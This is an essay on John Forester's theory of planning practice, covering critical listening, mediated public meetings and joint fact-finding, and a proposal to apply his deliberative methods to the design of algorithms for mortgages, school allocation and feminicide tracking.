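Forester takes from the American philosopher John Dewey the idea that people should treat their beliefs as experiments and revise them in light of experience. Dewey also thought that a society needs many different people to take part in this to find out what is true. *A Beckon to the Makings, Workings and Doings of Human Beings* (2011), a review of Forester's work, traces his commitment to democracy to this argument and identifies the planner's core task as protecting the participation of people whom institutions normally exclude. One reason to protect it is fairness, and another is that a group without tenants is more likely to be wrong about what tenants need.

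Forester drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to judge the discussion itself. Habermas asked under what conditions people could regard a democratic agreement as legitimate, and described an "ideal speech situation" in which only the better argument carries weight. No public meeting is like that, and critics have often accused planning theorists who cite Habermas of believing that one could be. Forester replies that he used the ideal as a standard for noticing when a meeting shuts people out because of their race, gender or class, never as a practical goal. The reply is reasonable, but such a standard can show only that a meeting fell short, not how far it can fall short before its conclusions stop deserving respect.

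Habermas also observed that people in ordinary conversation take four things for granted, and Forester turned these into questions that a listener can ask about any claim. Is it true? Is it legitimate, meaning that the speaker has the authority to make it? Is it sincere? And is it clear, in its wording and in how it frames the issue? Forester added the question of what happens when listeners assume that the answers are yes. They believe the claim, consent to the speaker's authority, trust the speaker's motives and turn their attention where the speaker directs it. In *Critical Theory, Public Policy, and Planning Practice*, Forester argues that planners and policy analysts influence the public largely by selecting what people pay attention to.

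Allegheny County concluded that the latest update to its housing score "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". A listener could check whether this is true against the county's own figures on women's share of the top scores, but that arithmetic would not settle whether the claim is legitimate, sincere or clear. To judge its legitimacy, the listener would ask who gave the department the right to decide what counts as substantial. On sincerity, the listener might note that the department was assessing its own tool, although an agency can be sincere and still be mistaken. The county's sentence is easy to understand, but its focus on overall allocation draws attention away from the women who would have had a top score under the old weights.

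### Critical listening

Forester's critical listener considers what a speaker says, what the speaker leaves out, and who has the standing to be believed. As Gosciak and colleagues describe it, this means questioning people who say "trust me" or who rely on their status as professionals. It also means noticing when a group ignores a good point because of who made it.

An incident in Uppsala, Sweden, shows how hard this is even for planners who want to do it. Before the formal consultation meetings on a large construction scheme in the district of Gottsunda, the planners held a workshop at a local school. During the introduction a pupil called out "Don't ruin Gottsunda!" One planner told Martin Westin, Forester's other co-author, that the pupil had seemed brave and well informed, but then began to wonder whether she understood the plans or was repeating something from home. Either way the remark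 was worth following up, since even her parents' words would tell the planners something about adults who had not yet come to any meeting. The obvious question was what she thought the scheme would ruin.

Listeners can also believe too much of what they hear. Forester (2010), in *Inventer des espaces d'(im)possibilités dans les professions d'urbanisme et de design*, compares many planners and social scientists to spectators at a high-stakes poker game who can see the players bluffing but, out of respect for other people's identities, take every statement at face value. When a party announces that its values rule out any compromise, such listeners conclude that nothing can be done, where an experienced mediator would see several possibilities.

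In *Theory for Practice*, Forester (1999) examines what can happen when someone at a meeting appeals to a deeply held value. The paper is an example of what he calls theory *for* practice, which helps planners foresee specific kinds of trouble and find ways to avoid them. On this view, planning theory is "what planners need when they get stuck".

| | The speaker means it | The speaker is bluffing |
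|---|---|---|
| **The planner believes it** | The two can explore the issue together | The speaker can exploit the planner |
| **The planner suspects a bluff** | The speaker feels insulted and the relationship suffers | Both sides haggle over fixed positions |

Only one of the four outcomes is good, and the planner does not know which column applies. The planner can respond by not settling on belief or disbelief too soon. Forester suggests treating what a religious leader or an environmentalist says at the outset as provisional, because people shape an opening statement to suit the occasion. A planner who asks "What would you be most worried about losing?" shows respect to a sincere speaker and gives a bluffer little to exploit.

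Howell Baum, a planning scholar who has known Forester since they were graduate students, is less optimistic than Forester about what good listening can achieve. After talking to hundreds of practitioners, Baum was struck by how often habits of mind keep people from judging realistically what is possible. People overestimate the chance of getting what they want, exaggerate or ignore what they fear, and put defending themselves first. Planners do the same, so Forester's four questions, which are about the speaker, would do more good if planners also asked them about their own claims.

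### Communicative planning and critical pragmatism

In the 1990s other planning theorists, including Patsy Healey and Judith Innes, were also studying how planners talk and listen. Their field came to be known as communicative planning. Its members looked for rationality in open argument among the people concerned, rather than in an expert who works out the answer. *Communicative Planning Theory Following Deliberative Democracy Theory* reports that since the late 1990s critics have called the approach idealistic, utopian and even naive, partly because it aims for consensus.

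Forester does not use the label "communicative planning". All planners communicate, he says, so the term is about as informative as "air-breathing planning", and he worries that it hides questions of power. He looks for "working agreements", in which the parties settle what to do next but may still disagree about why, and has little interest in consensus. In his example, people who differ over what their gods require of them can still agree on where to put the stop signs. The mediator Mike Hughes similarly brought gay activists and religious fundamentalists together in Colorado to set priorities for spending on AIDS.

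Such agreements often depend on the parties wanting different things. Suppose neighbours object to a shelter mainly because they fear noise at night, while the charity that runs it mainly wants more beds. The neighbours could accept ten more beds in return for a staffed entrance after dark. Each side gives up something it cares about less, and neither has to adopt the other's view of homelessness.

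However, the people who would sleep in the shelter had no part in that deal, and it might suit them badly. Forester accepts that agreement alone proves little, and he borrows four tests from Lawrence Susskind, an MIT planning scholar and mediator. The first is whether the process was fair, especially in whom it included, and the deal between the neighbours and the charity fails it. The others are whether the parties gained as much as they could have, whether they used the best information available, and whether they can reopen the agreement if circumstances change.

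Forester calls his approach critical pragmatism. It is pragmatic because it deals with planners' everyday problem of getting something done, and critical because it is also concerned with how good the result is and for whom. In Gosciak and colleagues' summary of its main features, practitioners judge the outcome as well as the process, and value several kinds of knowledge while watching how power affects which claims people accept. They pay close attention to how people communicate and how the process is designed, and they try to move from criticising a situation to imagining a better one.

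In his later work Forester reduced the practitioner's task to three questions: what matters to people, what do we know, and what can we do? A group that skips the first may solve the wrong problem, one that skips the second will act stupidly, and one that skips the third will not act at all. Forester used these questions to analyse a project from years earlier in New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a community organisation asked Cornell's planning department for a recovery plan for the Lower Ninth Ward, a historic African American district. Kenneth Reardon, who led the work, brought in more than 90 students and staff from three universities. They asked residents how they wanted to rebuild, surveyed the height of the land and the storm damage to find out whether rebuilding was feasible, and used the results in negotiations with officials. At the time, outsiders were proposing to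 "green the Ninth" instead of letting people return. The survey gave weight to the residents' wishes, but it could not have shown by itself that people were organised and ready to come back.

### Practice stories

Much of the evidence for these ideas comes from what Forester calls practice stories or profiles. He came across the method while using a grant for improving undergraduate teaching to bring former students' experiences into the classroom. An interviewer asks a practitioner to describe one piece of work in detail and keeps asking what they did next. An editor then usually removes the questions, leaving a continuous account in the practitioner's own words. A good profile includes hesitations, worries, hunches and mistakes as well as decisions. Forester's essay *Exploring urban practice in a democratising society* (2007) gives advice on collecting and analysing such accounts.

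Interviewers ask "how" and avoid "why". If someone asked a manager in Allegheny County why homelessness counts for half of the housing score, the manager would probably give a justification, possibly one that the department worked out afterwards. If asked "How did you arrive at a half?", the manager would have to recall who was in the room, which other figures they tried and who objected. Forester also prefers questions that treat the person as an actor rather than a spectator. "What did you do when the residents walked out?" gets a more useful answer than "What do you think of public participation?"

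Many students like Forester's practice stories. One told him, "Finally, I can explain to my mum what planners really do". But Daniela De Leo, who collected such stories with Forester in Italy and taught with them in Rome between 2019 and 2023, found that some students could not see how to apply the planners' experiences to their own projects. De Leo thinks they were looking for technical solutions and missed the motives and emotions behind the planners' actions. Still, the students' difficulty was real, because a story shows how one person handled one situation, and readers have to judge for themselves which parts would work elsewhere.

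### How far the stories can be trusted

The method has obvious weaknesses as evidence. The practitioners are not a representative sample. Charles Hoch, a planning scholar and long-standing colleague of Forester, says that Forester chooses people for their record and reputation in making plans to remedy injustice. De Leo recalls that the first group in Italy consisted mostly of planners who were friends. One retired professor who took part in an interview thought the outcome was more like reportage than research.

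The accounts are also retrospective, and usually come from the person who was in charge. Reardon, who ran the New Orleans project, writes that its plan "is credited with" greatly increasing federal money for the Lower Ninth Ward. Forester helped to prepare the plan and later analysed the work. Their involvement doesn't make the claim false, but an outsider would want to see the budget figures and hear from the officials who allocated the money. The book about the project is less open to these doubts than most practice stories, because a dozen students wrote their own accounts the following year and the book covers failures as well as achievements.

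The lack of a comparison is more serious. Baum asks why the practitioners in the profiles can listen and speak openly when so many others can't, suggests that they are less afraid of conflict, and rules out the possibility that they work in easier conditions. But stories about exceptional people can't settle this, because they don't show how many ordinary planners listened just as carefully and failed. If a patient mediator and a skilled bully both reach agreements in towns where the parties were tired of fighting, the approach of whichever one Forester interviewed will appear to have produced the agreement.

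Forester's work in Cleveland comes closest to a comparison. Norman Krumholz directed the city's planning from 1969 to 1979 and tried to give more choices to residents who had few. He served under three very different mayors, and reported that the conservative Republican Ralph Perk supported most of the planners' proposals as much as the liberal Carl Stokes had. So the planners' influence apparently did not depend on having a political ally as mayor, though this too relies on Krumholz's own account. The Cleveland case is also evidence against the complaint that Forester collects only successes. Hoch notes that Krumholz did not achieve the plan's egalitarian goals, and that the account includes miscalculations and poor judgements. In 2018 Forester helped edit a set of articles on what planners can learn from their mistakes.

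Forester defends the stories because they show what practitioners noticed, tried and worried about, which general theories of planning tend to leave out. He does not present them as proof that a technique works. He concedes that they record projects imperfectly, and he and Krumholz wrote that they distrusted "the search for recipe-like answers". This is a good defence if readers treat a practitioner's account as Forester advises planners to treat a party's opening statement, by taking it seriously and then following it up. It would not support a claim that deliberation produces better decisions than a survey or a vote.

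One way to follow up is to study meetings directly, as Forester did when he analysed the conversation at a city planning staff meeting in a small New York municipality. Westin and colleagues observed facilitators in two Swedish projects on wildlife and forestry and found that they alternated between inviting argument and taking charge. After a stretch of argument, the facilitators had to reassert their authority to keep the meeting on course. They often did this by intuition, so a facilitator might well leave it out of a story told years later. Researchers still have to ask facilitators what they were afraid of or decided not to say, because a transcript does not show this.

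## How a deliberative public meeting is prepared and run

The success of a public meeting depends largely on preparation that the audience never sees, such as wording the invitation, deciding whom to telephone first and agreeing with officials how they will behave. Forester calls this process design. In *Reflections on Public Participation*, Forester (2026) explains it through three disputes, as described to him by the mediators who handled them. Like most practice stories, these accounts come from the people in charge, but legal writers independently recorded the events of one dispute.

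### Why "debate" was the wrong word

A national firm offered to build a waste incinerator in a small municipality near Toronto. The council saw tax revenue, jobs and an answer to its rubbish problem. Residents feared for their health, doubted the councillors' motives and began to organise. The mayor announced a "public debate" in a hockey arena with room for 700 people, and asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to be on hand.

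The council then found Laurence Sherman, an architect and planner, to run the meeting. According to Carleton University's *Laurence Sherman*, he had trained in negotiation with Lawrence Susskind. Sherman agreed to do it on two conditions. The council had to re-advertise the event at once as an open public discussion, and councillors had to attend, listen and visibly take notes, but not make speeches.

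People invited to a debate prepare a case, look for weaknesses in the other side's and expect somebody to lose. Sherman thought that the more people came to fight, the less they would listen, and the mayor evidently expected a fight too. Forester adds that this is partly a matter of language. In English a debate has winners and losers, whereas people invited to one in France or Italy expect to discuss and explore arguments.

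Sherman opened by telling the audience that they all had one thing in common, the need for more information. He recalls that the room settled down at once, that everyone who wanted to speak got a turn, and that people left knowing what would happen next and how they could take part. The council later called a special referendum, and voters rejected the incinerator.

The new word could not have done this if the councillors had made speeches, because residents would soon have noticed that only the wording on the posters had changed. Even so, the meeting was more an unusually good consultation than a full deliberation. If all 700 people had spoken for one minute each, it would have lasted almost twelve hours, so most of them must have come and gone without speaking. Nothing in Sherman's account suggests that they worked out alternatives to the incinerator, and the eventual choice was a yes or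 a no.

### A study group in Hawaii

In 1995 the Hawaii Supreme Court confirmed that Native Hawaiians may enter undeveloped private land to gather plants and follow other traditional practices. Landowners, developers and title insurance companies complained that the ruling made land harder to sell and finance. *The Backlash Against PASH* (1998), a law review comment whose author opposed their campaign, describes a bill that followed in the state senate. It would have required people to register their traditional practices and allowed those practices only on land without improvements. The bill counted a path as an improvement, so people could have lost the right to gather plants on land where generations of gathering had worn a path.

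More than 90 per cent of the testimony at the hearing opposed the bill, but a week later the committee passed it unanimously. Hula practitioners then held a 24-hour vigil at the Capitol, and a senator who had voted for the bill tore it up in front of the crowd. After a hearing on a similar House bill, the committee's chair shelved it and urged the two sides to work out a solution together.

The state planning office hired the mediator Peter Adler, who began by talking separately to Native Hawaiians and business people. He asked them who should take part, what the specific issues were, and what kind of conversation they would be comfortable with. The group that eventually met had fifteen members from Native Hawaiian, environmental, development, title insurance and government circles, including a founder of the coalition that had held the vigil.

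Adler called it a "study group" because he did not want people to arrive ready to make deals. As he expected, they still arrived with ready-made answers, and he tried to get them to put these off. Once the members had got used to one another, he asked, "What information don't we have?" They chose the most important gaps and decided who would fill them and how. Nobody had to concede anything to answer the question. A developer and a hula teacher who disagree about everything else might both admit that they do not know how many people gather plants on private land. Adler called ignorance their common enemy in such cases. If someone still insisted on having the solution, he might call a break and ask privately, "You may have an answer, but can you sell it?" Resilience's *Democracy Rising* describes a similar exercise for divided groups, in which people may only list and rank open questions,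 leaving the answers for later.

The House had asked for a consensus on how to regulate the gathering rights. The study group first asked whether the rights were causing a problem and, if so, how big it was. After three months it took its findings to communities around the islands, and before the 1998 session it advised the legislature to pass no law. According to Adler, the business members who had first asked for regulation now said that it was far too early to regulate and that doing so would make the conflict worse.

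Poynton (1998), in *Recognition of Native Rights in Hawaii*, reports that the legislature decided not to legislate until Native Hawaiians reached a consensus. The outcome is well documented, but the reason for it is less clear. The business members had just watched protesters defeat one bill and had good reason to expect the next to fail too. The discussions may have changed their minds about the problem, or may have given them a dignified way to drop a fight they were losing. Either way, the case is evidence against the common suspicion that mediators always steer a group towards doing something. According to the Hawaii Office of Planning's *Hawaiian Traditional and Customary Gathering Rights Project*, the state consulted the study group again for work it finished in 2002, which gave counties guidelines on gathering rights to use when issuing coastal permits.

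### Chapters instead of grievances in California

Off-road motorcyclists in California and their opponents had been attacking one another in the press, the courts and politics for twenty years. The opponents included environmentalists, hikers, hunters and horse riders. The state parks department brought in a labour mediator, whom the parties fired after about two meetings. The state then turned to Lisa Beutler, who had been a motorcycle police officer in the parks and so knew the land, the machines and the bureaucracy.

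To set an agenda, Beutler asked the group to imagine that they were writing a book about the best possible programme for off-road vehicles, and drew its chapters on the board as they called them out. She avoided the more obvious question of what their issues were. Someone asked that might well answer that Joe is a jerk, and Joe would reply in kind, but nobody would propose "Joe is a jerk" as a chapter heading. People looked at the wall instead of at each other, and they named chapters, such as soils, sound and the steepness of trails, on which the group could then call in experts.

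The exercise did not end the anger, and Beutler did not want it to. She told Forester that angry people want something to work properly, and that "conflict is always better than apathy". Some participants had been shot during the dispute. Beutler acknowledged that she could do nothing about that, then asked whether the situation was working for anyone in the room and what they would be willing to do to get out of it. She estimated that she had to say this twenty times.

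Forester credits the process with a new vehicle noise standard that varied by place, and with a permanent round table where the parties monitored vehicle use in the parks and recommended changes in the law. He gives no figures for noise or damage to wildlife afterwards, so it is hard to judge what the parks gained. But people who had refused to work with one mediator after two meetings wrote rules together with another, and the difference in method is a plausible reason.

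### Why negotiation comes last

Forester uses these cases to derive a sequence of steps, from diagnosis to negotiation. Each step provides what the next one needs, and each can fail in a different way.

| Stage | What the organiser does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Finds out what the dispute is about and who cares enough to meet | Picks the wrong kind of process, as the mayor did with the debate |
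| Convene | Brings the parties together on terms they accept | Leaves out people who matter, or lets those present attack one another |
| Learn | Helps the parties find out what they need from experts and from each other | The parties make a short-sighted agreement based on poor information |
| Invent | Gets the parties to devise several options | The parties settle too early on a few familiar ones |
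| Negotiate | Helps the parties trade and commit themselves | Each side assumes that the other will never agree, or prefers revenge |

Suppose hikers and motorcyclists share 40 trails and begin by negotiating. Each side demands all 40, and after a bitter month each gets 20. If they had first spent an afternoon listening to motorcycles at different distances, they might have found that the hikers could accept quiet machines on most trails but not loud ones anywhere. The riders might then have fitted better silencers and kept 30 trails, while the hikers had less noise on all of them. Forester calls an agreement like the even split "lose-lose" because both sides could have done better, though they rarely discover this, since they never see the option they missed.

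In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. The California parties had to form some idea of the issues before they knew which experts to invite, and a group that learns something surprising may find that it has left out someone important and must convene again. Adler planned for this by having the members go back to their communities before they made any recommendation. A deadline can also force people to negotiate before they have finished learning, and an organiser who refused to let them might lose the chance of any agreement.

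Forester calls the ways organisers damage such a process "deliberative malpractice". They may shut out or humiliate some of the parties, let experts intimidate people who know the place, or narrow the question before anyone has explored it. They often do this unintentionally. For example, a planner may invite the people affected by a landfill today but forget those who live where the lorries will go next year, probably because the address list is old.

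The comparison with medicine is useful because it treats bad meetings as a matter of professional skill, whereas many officials blame difficult residents. But it is incomplete, because doctors can usually say what a competent colleague would have done, while planners have no agreed standard. For example, Forester warns against meetings where experts must speak first and lay people last. Yet Sherman's meeting also began with a few introductory speakers and went well, so who speaks first may matter less than whether anyone can question the speakers.

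### Dialogue, debate and negotiation

The person chairing a meeting needs to know what sort of conversation it is. Forester (2006), in *Challenges of Deliberation and Participation*, distinguishes facilitating a dialogue, in which people try to understand one another, from moderating a debate, in which they test arguments, and from mediating a negotiation, in which they try to agree on what to do.

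If a woman at the incinerator meeting says, "Your lorries will go past my daughter's school," a facilitator would ask what worries her most and make sure that the others had heard the answer. A moderator would give the firm the same amount of time to reply, perhaps with traffic figures. A mediator would ask which route or delivery hours she could accept, and then ask the firm what it would need in return. All three responses are sensible, but they can have different results. The facilitator might find out that she fears the fumes more than the traffic, and the firm's reply to the moderator might show that she is wrong about the route. Only the mediator's questions are likely to produce a new route.

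Dialogue suits people who misunderstand or avoid one another and have no decision to make yet. In *Los enfoques deliberativos y participativos en la construcción de lugares*, a talk on how communities improve shared spaces, Forester (2023) mentions members of different religious communities near Manchester who began meeting regularly to learn about one another. Their meetings could be worthwhile without producing any agreement. Dialogue may not be enough for a town that has to sign or reject a contract by June, because residents could understand one another perfectly and still not decide in time.

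Negotiation suits parties who depend on one another and can give as well as take. The California riders and hikers had each tried for twenty years to win outright and failed. Negotiation is a poor fit when people are expected to trade away a right. The state's highest court had just confirmed Native Hawaiians' rights, which may be another reason why "study group" was a better name than "mediation". The mediator must also be acceptable to everyone, which is awkward for a city planner whose employer has a stake in the result. Forester and colleagues describe one way around this, in which one member of the planning staff negotiates for the city while a colleague mediates.

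Forester prefers mediation to debate. In his 2006 essay, he describes moderators as treating passion as a threat to reason and expecting people to hold to their positions, while mediators treat it as energy and expect people to learn. This description is harsh on moderators. As Forester and colleagues acknowledge, clear and fair rules for argument give people a voice and can make a process more open. Debate is better when people need to test a claim or hold someone to account. If a firm states that its chimney is safe, residents need an opponent who can cross-examine the firm's engineer, because a friendly exchange of concerns could leave a false figure unchallenged. Debate also suits a choice between two fixed options. Once the council near Toronto had called its referendum, voters had to choose yes or no and needed to hear the strongest case for each. Sherman was right to reject a debate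 mainly because it would have come first, before people knew enough to argue well.

### Joint fact-finding

Parties to a technical dispute often hire their own experts. The firm's engineer may find the emissions harmless while the residents' engineer finds them dangerous, and everyone else learns only that experts can disagree. In joint fact-finding, the opposing parties decide together what they need to know, starting with Adler's question about missing information. They then choose someone all sides trust to find it out, and agree on the method before anyone knows the result. A party that has already approved the method will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome answer.

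Experts play an important role by answering the group's questions, but they leave the decision to others. Forester wants them "on tap, not on top". His example is a bridge over the St Croix River, between Minnesota and Wisconsin, that people had argued about for thirty years. The mediator Mike Hughes brought together 28 parties, including preservationists, environmentalists, business interests and government agencies. With advice from highway engineers, they worked out a design and a way to build it.

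Experts also have to learn from residents. *Moving Public Participation beyond Compliance* (Leong, Forester and Decker, 2009) reports one government scientist's view that people whose local knowledge is dismissed will dismiss expert knowledge in return. For example, a resident may know that smoke from the old factory always settled in one valley, and an engineer who ignores this might put the air monitor in the wrong place.

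Joint fact-finding favours whoever benefits from the status quo, because nothing changes while the parties gather information. Its supporters seldom discuss this bias. In Hawaii the delay left the court's ruling in force, which favoured the Native Hawaiians. If people were already breathing smoke from an incinerator, agreeing to study the matter for another year would favour its owner. The parties can reduce this bias by setting a date for the results and agreeing on what will happen in the meantime.

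### How organisers earn trust

People who distrust the organiser will not believe the facts, however carefully a group collects them. Leong and colleagues asked people who had planned or run public participation on American federal land what had worked. The interviewees had experience of both formal hearings and more cooperative methods, and many spoke warmly of the cooperative ones. The researchers did not interview the residents who had attended, so the study is better evidence of what organisers do than of how much the public came to trust them.

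Several interviewees started by going where people already gathered. Staff of one park met residents in churches and coffee shops and asked about their everyday concerns before raising the park's plans. Another agency wanted to restore the habitat of an endangered species and found that local people did not care about the species. They worried that young people were leaving the area and wanted more campsites. The agency then planned the restoration work so that it would also serve these aims. A hearing on the species would probably have drawn only a few people who loved or hated it.

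Shared meals and outings serve a purpose that formal sessions cannot. People who walk a field with an opponent see what the opponent sees, and have time to ask questions that would sound hostile across a table. In one dispute over a twenty-year land management plan, six years of conventional consultation had produced no agreement. The agency then held workshops on each group's concerns and took people on weekend field trips, where they ate together. Within about three years the plan was in operation. A large landowner had voluntarily changed how it managed its land, an environmental group had taken on the monitoring, and both now met the agency regularly to review the data. The meals were only part of the new approach, so they don't account for all of this progress.

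Organisers need to respond to participants' fear and anger before turning to the agenda. Forester advises them to listen past the first fifteen minutes to find out what really worries people. Sherman's councillors showed that they were listening by taking notes, which matters when people suspect that officials have already decided. But officials can take notes and then ignore them, a routine one interviewee called "invite–inform–ignore".

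For this reason, organisers have to say at the start what will happen to people's contributions. One consultant summed up the public's question as "how are you going to use our input?" An honest answer may disappoint people because federal agencies cannot legally hand over their decisions, and several interviewees said so openly. Agencies could still promise to explain why they had rejected a proposal, and people can check whether they kept that promise. One interviewee thought that trust built in this way could take two years to develop and that a single breach would end it.

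Building relationships before a meeting can change how a crowd behaves. A manager who had often faced abuse at public meetings spent time getting to know people in the community. When a man began to attack him personally at a later meeting, someone else in the audience stood up and told the man to be quiet because they wanted to hear the manager. Organisers should be a little wary of this kind of success, because the man's criticism may have been valid.

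### Three minutes a speaker

Most people who have taken part in a public decision know only the formal hearing, where each speaker gets about three minutes and officials listen. Forester has called such hearings "public processes from hell". Speakers have to decide what to say before hearing anyone else, announce it, and then defend it against attack. With 40 speakers, the statements alone take two hours. If the tenth speaker answers a question the third raised, the third has no turn left to respond.

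The format also affects people who never speak. One manager described a typical meeting of about 30 people at which three or four talk. The rest came because they care about the place, each with a slightly different worry. By the end they feel they have to side with one of the speakers, even if they don't quite agree with any of them, and the group divides into two camps.

Forester compares the hearing with other ways of deciding by asking how many people have a voice and how well the parties can negotiate. A hearing gives many people a voice but doesn't let them negotiate. In a back-room deal, a few people negotiate well at everyone else's expense. Routine administration offers neither voice nor negotiation, which is acceptable when the problem is stable and experts know how to handle it. A mediated negotiation is supposed to offer both. But Adler's study group could negotiate partly because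 it had only fifteen members, and everyone else in Hawaii had to rely on those members to speak for them and report back.

One advantage of a public hearing is that anyone may walk in and speak, whether or not a mediator thinks they should take part, although the people who do are seldom a fair sample of the public. A hearing also leaves a record. In Hawaii, everyone could see that the senate committee had ignored the testimony against the gathering bill, and two weeks later hula practitioners came to the Capitol.

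American law often requires a hearing, but officials can add steps before it. They can appoint a task force or study group on their own authority and hold the hearing once people have some options to discuss. This takes more time and money at the start, and one consultant told Leong and colleagues that agencies tend to treat it as a luxury for years when they have money to spare. Several interviewees had seen agencies try it only after a dispute had deadlocked or a court had ordered more public involvement. By then, the parties usually no longer believed what the agency told them.

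## What deliberation would involve in the design of an algorithm

Gosciak and colleagues want people who build algorithms to work more like Forester's mediators. They recommend that practitioners reflect as they work, hold public meetings where divided groups can deliberate, listen critically while looking for creative settlements, and share practice stories.

A data scientist can start reflecting right away, even in an organisation that has no interest in deliberation. They can still use mathematics. Gosciak and colleagues see formulas as useful for experiments, so an analyst might calculate several fairness measures to learn what each would mean for applicants, without treating any of them as the definition of fairness. Practice stories are also easy to collect. Gosciak and colleagues hope these stories will help practitioners learn from one another, because most published accounts of participation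 in ML are detailed studies of one setting, and readers struggle to generalise from them. However, practice stories are also hard to generalise from.

Public meetings ask the most of an organisation, because they take time and money and may produce answers it does not want.

### Why meetings instead of interviews

Gosciak and colleagues observe that even projects strongly committed to justice often rely on interviews. Suppose a researcher interviews a tenant and a landlord separately. The tenant complains that landlords start eviction proceedings after one missed payment, and the landlord that tenants never call to explain. The researcher must then decide alone how an algorithm should treat a missed payment. In a meeting, the tenant and the landlord would have to answer each other. They might find that an early phone call would prevent many of the cases the algorithm was supposed to sort.

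Gosciak and colleagues want such exchanges throughout the design process. An organiser could hold one meeting or hundreds, in large halls or small groups, as long as the people affected take a real part. This flexibility makes the advice easy to adapt, but it also makes it easy for an organisation to claim to have followed the advice.

Interviews have the advantage of privacy. A tenant might tell a researcher about an undeclared lodger but probably wouldn't mention it in front of the landlord. Adler talked to each side separately before convening the study group in Hawaii, which suggests using interviews to prepare for a meeting rather than to replace it.

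### Mortgages, school places and feminicide records

Gosciak and colleagues apply their recommendations to three existing cases. One is mortgage lending in the United States, where lenders rely on automated underwriting and on credit scores such as "Classic FICO". Journalists at The Markup found racial gaps in lending decisions even after controlling for many kinds of public data that might explain them. Simple remedies, such as counting rent payments in credit scores, could allow more people to borrow. But federal agencies resisted updating the scores until recently, and many lenders follow federal guidelines to get the government's funding guarantees. A fairer model from a university therefore changes little unless federal policy changes too.

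The agencies already consult the public by publishing a proposed rule, inviting comments and then deciding whether to change it. A bankers' association and a housing charity can both send comments without having to answer each other. Gosciak and colleagues would bring the lenders' trade associations and community groups into the same sessions, and would make it easier for people with few resources to attend. They think the parties might then have accepted the use of rent payments in credit scores sooner. This is hard to assess, because nobody has shown that a lack of discussion caused the delay.

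Gosciak and colleagues consider this the hardest case because a national process would need support at the highest levels of the federal government and could take years. They compare it to the long, complicated revision of the US algorithm for allocating donated organs. But they see promise in the Federal Housing Finance Agency's proposal to hold stakeholder forums and listening sessions.

New York's school system is a more manageable case. Before 2003, almost a third of its students were not placed in any school they had chosen. The city now uses an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school may drop an applicant it had kept to make room for a new one it ranks higher. The process ends when no rejected student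 has another school to try. Students can't gain by misstating their preferences.

The algorithm left far fewer students unmatched. But families with little time or support still struggle with the system, and selective schools' admission criteria help keep the city's schools divided by race and income. The city has tried giving families better information and personalised advice, with some success. Gosciak and colleagues would add workshops and open listening sessions where the system's designers have to face parents' conflicting ideas of fairness. Parents there could question the admission criteria, which better advice leaves in place. The proposal is more feasible here because one public body runs the algorithm and has the authority to call meetings, although it serves about 900,000 students.

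Gosciak and colleagues also criticise San Francisco for a lack of in-depth public engagement. This may be true of its original lottery, but the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) made a considerable effort to consult the public when it redesigned the system. SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* (2023) lists 11 committee meetings, 12 community workshops and dozens of conversations with families and community groups before the Board adopted a new policy in 2020. The number of meetings doesn't measure how much the participants learned from one another, but a shortage of meetings can't explain the city's later troubles.

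The third case concerns feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Where governments fail to keep proper records, activists compile their own from news reports, which means reading about violence day after day. Researchers interviewed activist and civil society organisations and then worked with them on a model that finds relevant articles. The activists wanted to honour the women who had died, and they did not want a rigid definition of feminicide. After hearing from them, the researchers settled on partial automation rather than concluding that ML was unsuitable. The model sends email alerts, and the activists decide which cases count.

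Gosciak and colleagues regard this as a good example of creative negotiation. It was also the easiest case, because there were few regulations to satisfy and few serious conflicts among the participants. They suggest that a team following Forester might also have approached news organisations or governments. Including them would have brought in real disagreement, but the activists had started counting because official bodies had failed them, and they might reasonably have refused to spend time on talks with these institutions.

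Across the three cases, deliberation is easiest to arrange where people disagree least. The activists and researchers already mostly agreed, whereas the parties to the mortgage dispute have the most to settle and no obvious place to meet.

### Conditions and early attempts

The proposal is theoretical. Gosciak and colleagues held no meetings themselves, and their case studies reinterpret other people's projects. They are concerned mainly with allocation, such as who gets a loan or a school place, and much less with harms of representation, such as a system that depicts a group in a demeaning way. They expect their advice to work best where people have some commitment to fairness but disagree about how to achieve it, which may not describe a company whose priorities are cost and scale. Public meetings, unlike private reflection, also need an institution's support.

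These conditions rule out many of the worst cases. For example, an agency that wants an algorithm mainly to cut welfare spending does not meet them, and its clients may need legal help more than mediation.

As of December 2026, no published project appears to have tried the whole proposal, but some have tried parts of it. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a three-hour workshop in a neighbourhood of Utrecht, in the Netherlands, at the start of a modelling project. The participants included four people from the municipality, three from a neighbourhood cooperative and three from the grid operator, whose decisions limit what the others can do. The researchers proposed a policy question, which changed during the discussion. The participants then considered what area, period and social factors the model should cover. This is close to what Gosciak and colleagues recommend, because people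 with different roles discussed the problem before anyone modelled it.

Other projects have given discussion less time. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports two workshops with Kiva, a non-profit that lets people lend small sums to borrowers online. Participants discussed what would make its search results and personalised emails fair to borrowers and lenders. Each workshop lasted an hour, a format Kiva's leaders preferred. That is long enough to collect ideas but too short for opponents to investigate a disputed fact together.

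### What a meeting could decide at each stage

Gosciak and colleagues do not spell out what a meeting would decide at each stage of an ML project, but their argument suggests a division of labour like this:

| Stage | Question for the meeting | What participants need to see | What stays with engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | What should change, and would an algorithm help? | How staff decide now, and what else the money could buy | Judging whether the data could support a model |
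| Target | Which outcome should the model predict? | Sample applicants whose rank depends on the target | Measuring the outcome and testing the predictions |
| Data | Which records may the model use, and whom do they leave out? | A plain list of inputs and what each adds to accuracy | Cleaning, linking and protecting the records |
| Error trade-off | Which mistakes are worse, and who should bear them? | Numbers of people wrongly selected or missed in each group | Calculating the errors and ruling out impossible demands |
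| Appeal | Who can challenge a result, and on what grounds? | Real mistakes and how people discovered them | Tracing each score back to its inputs |
| Monitoring | What result would make us change or stop the system? | Regular figures on what happened to people | Collecting the figures and checking for faults |

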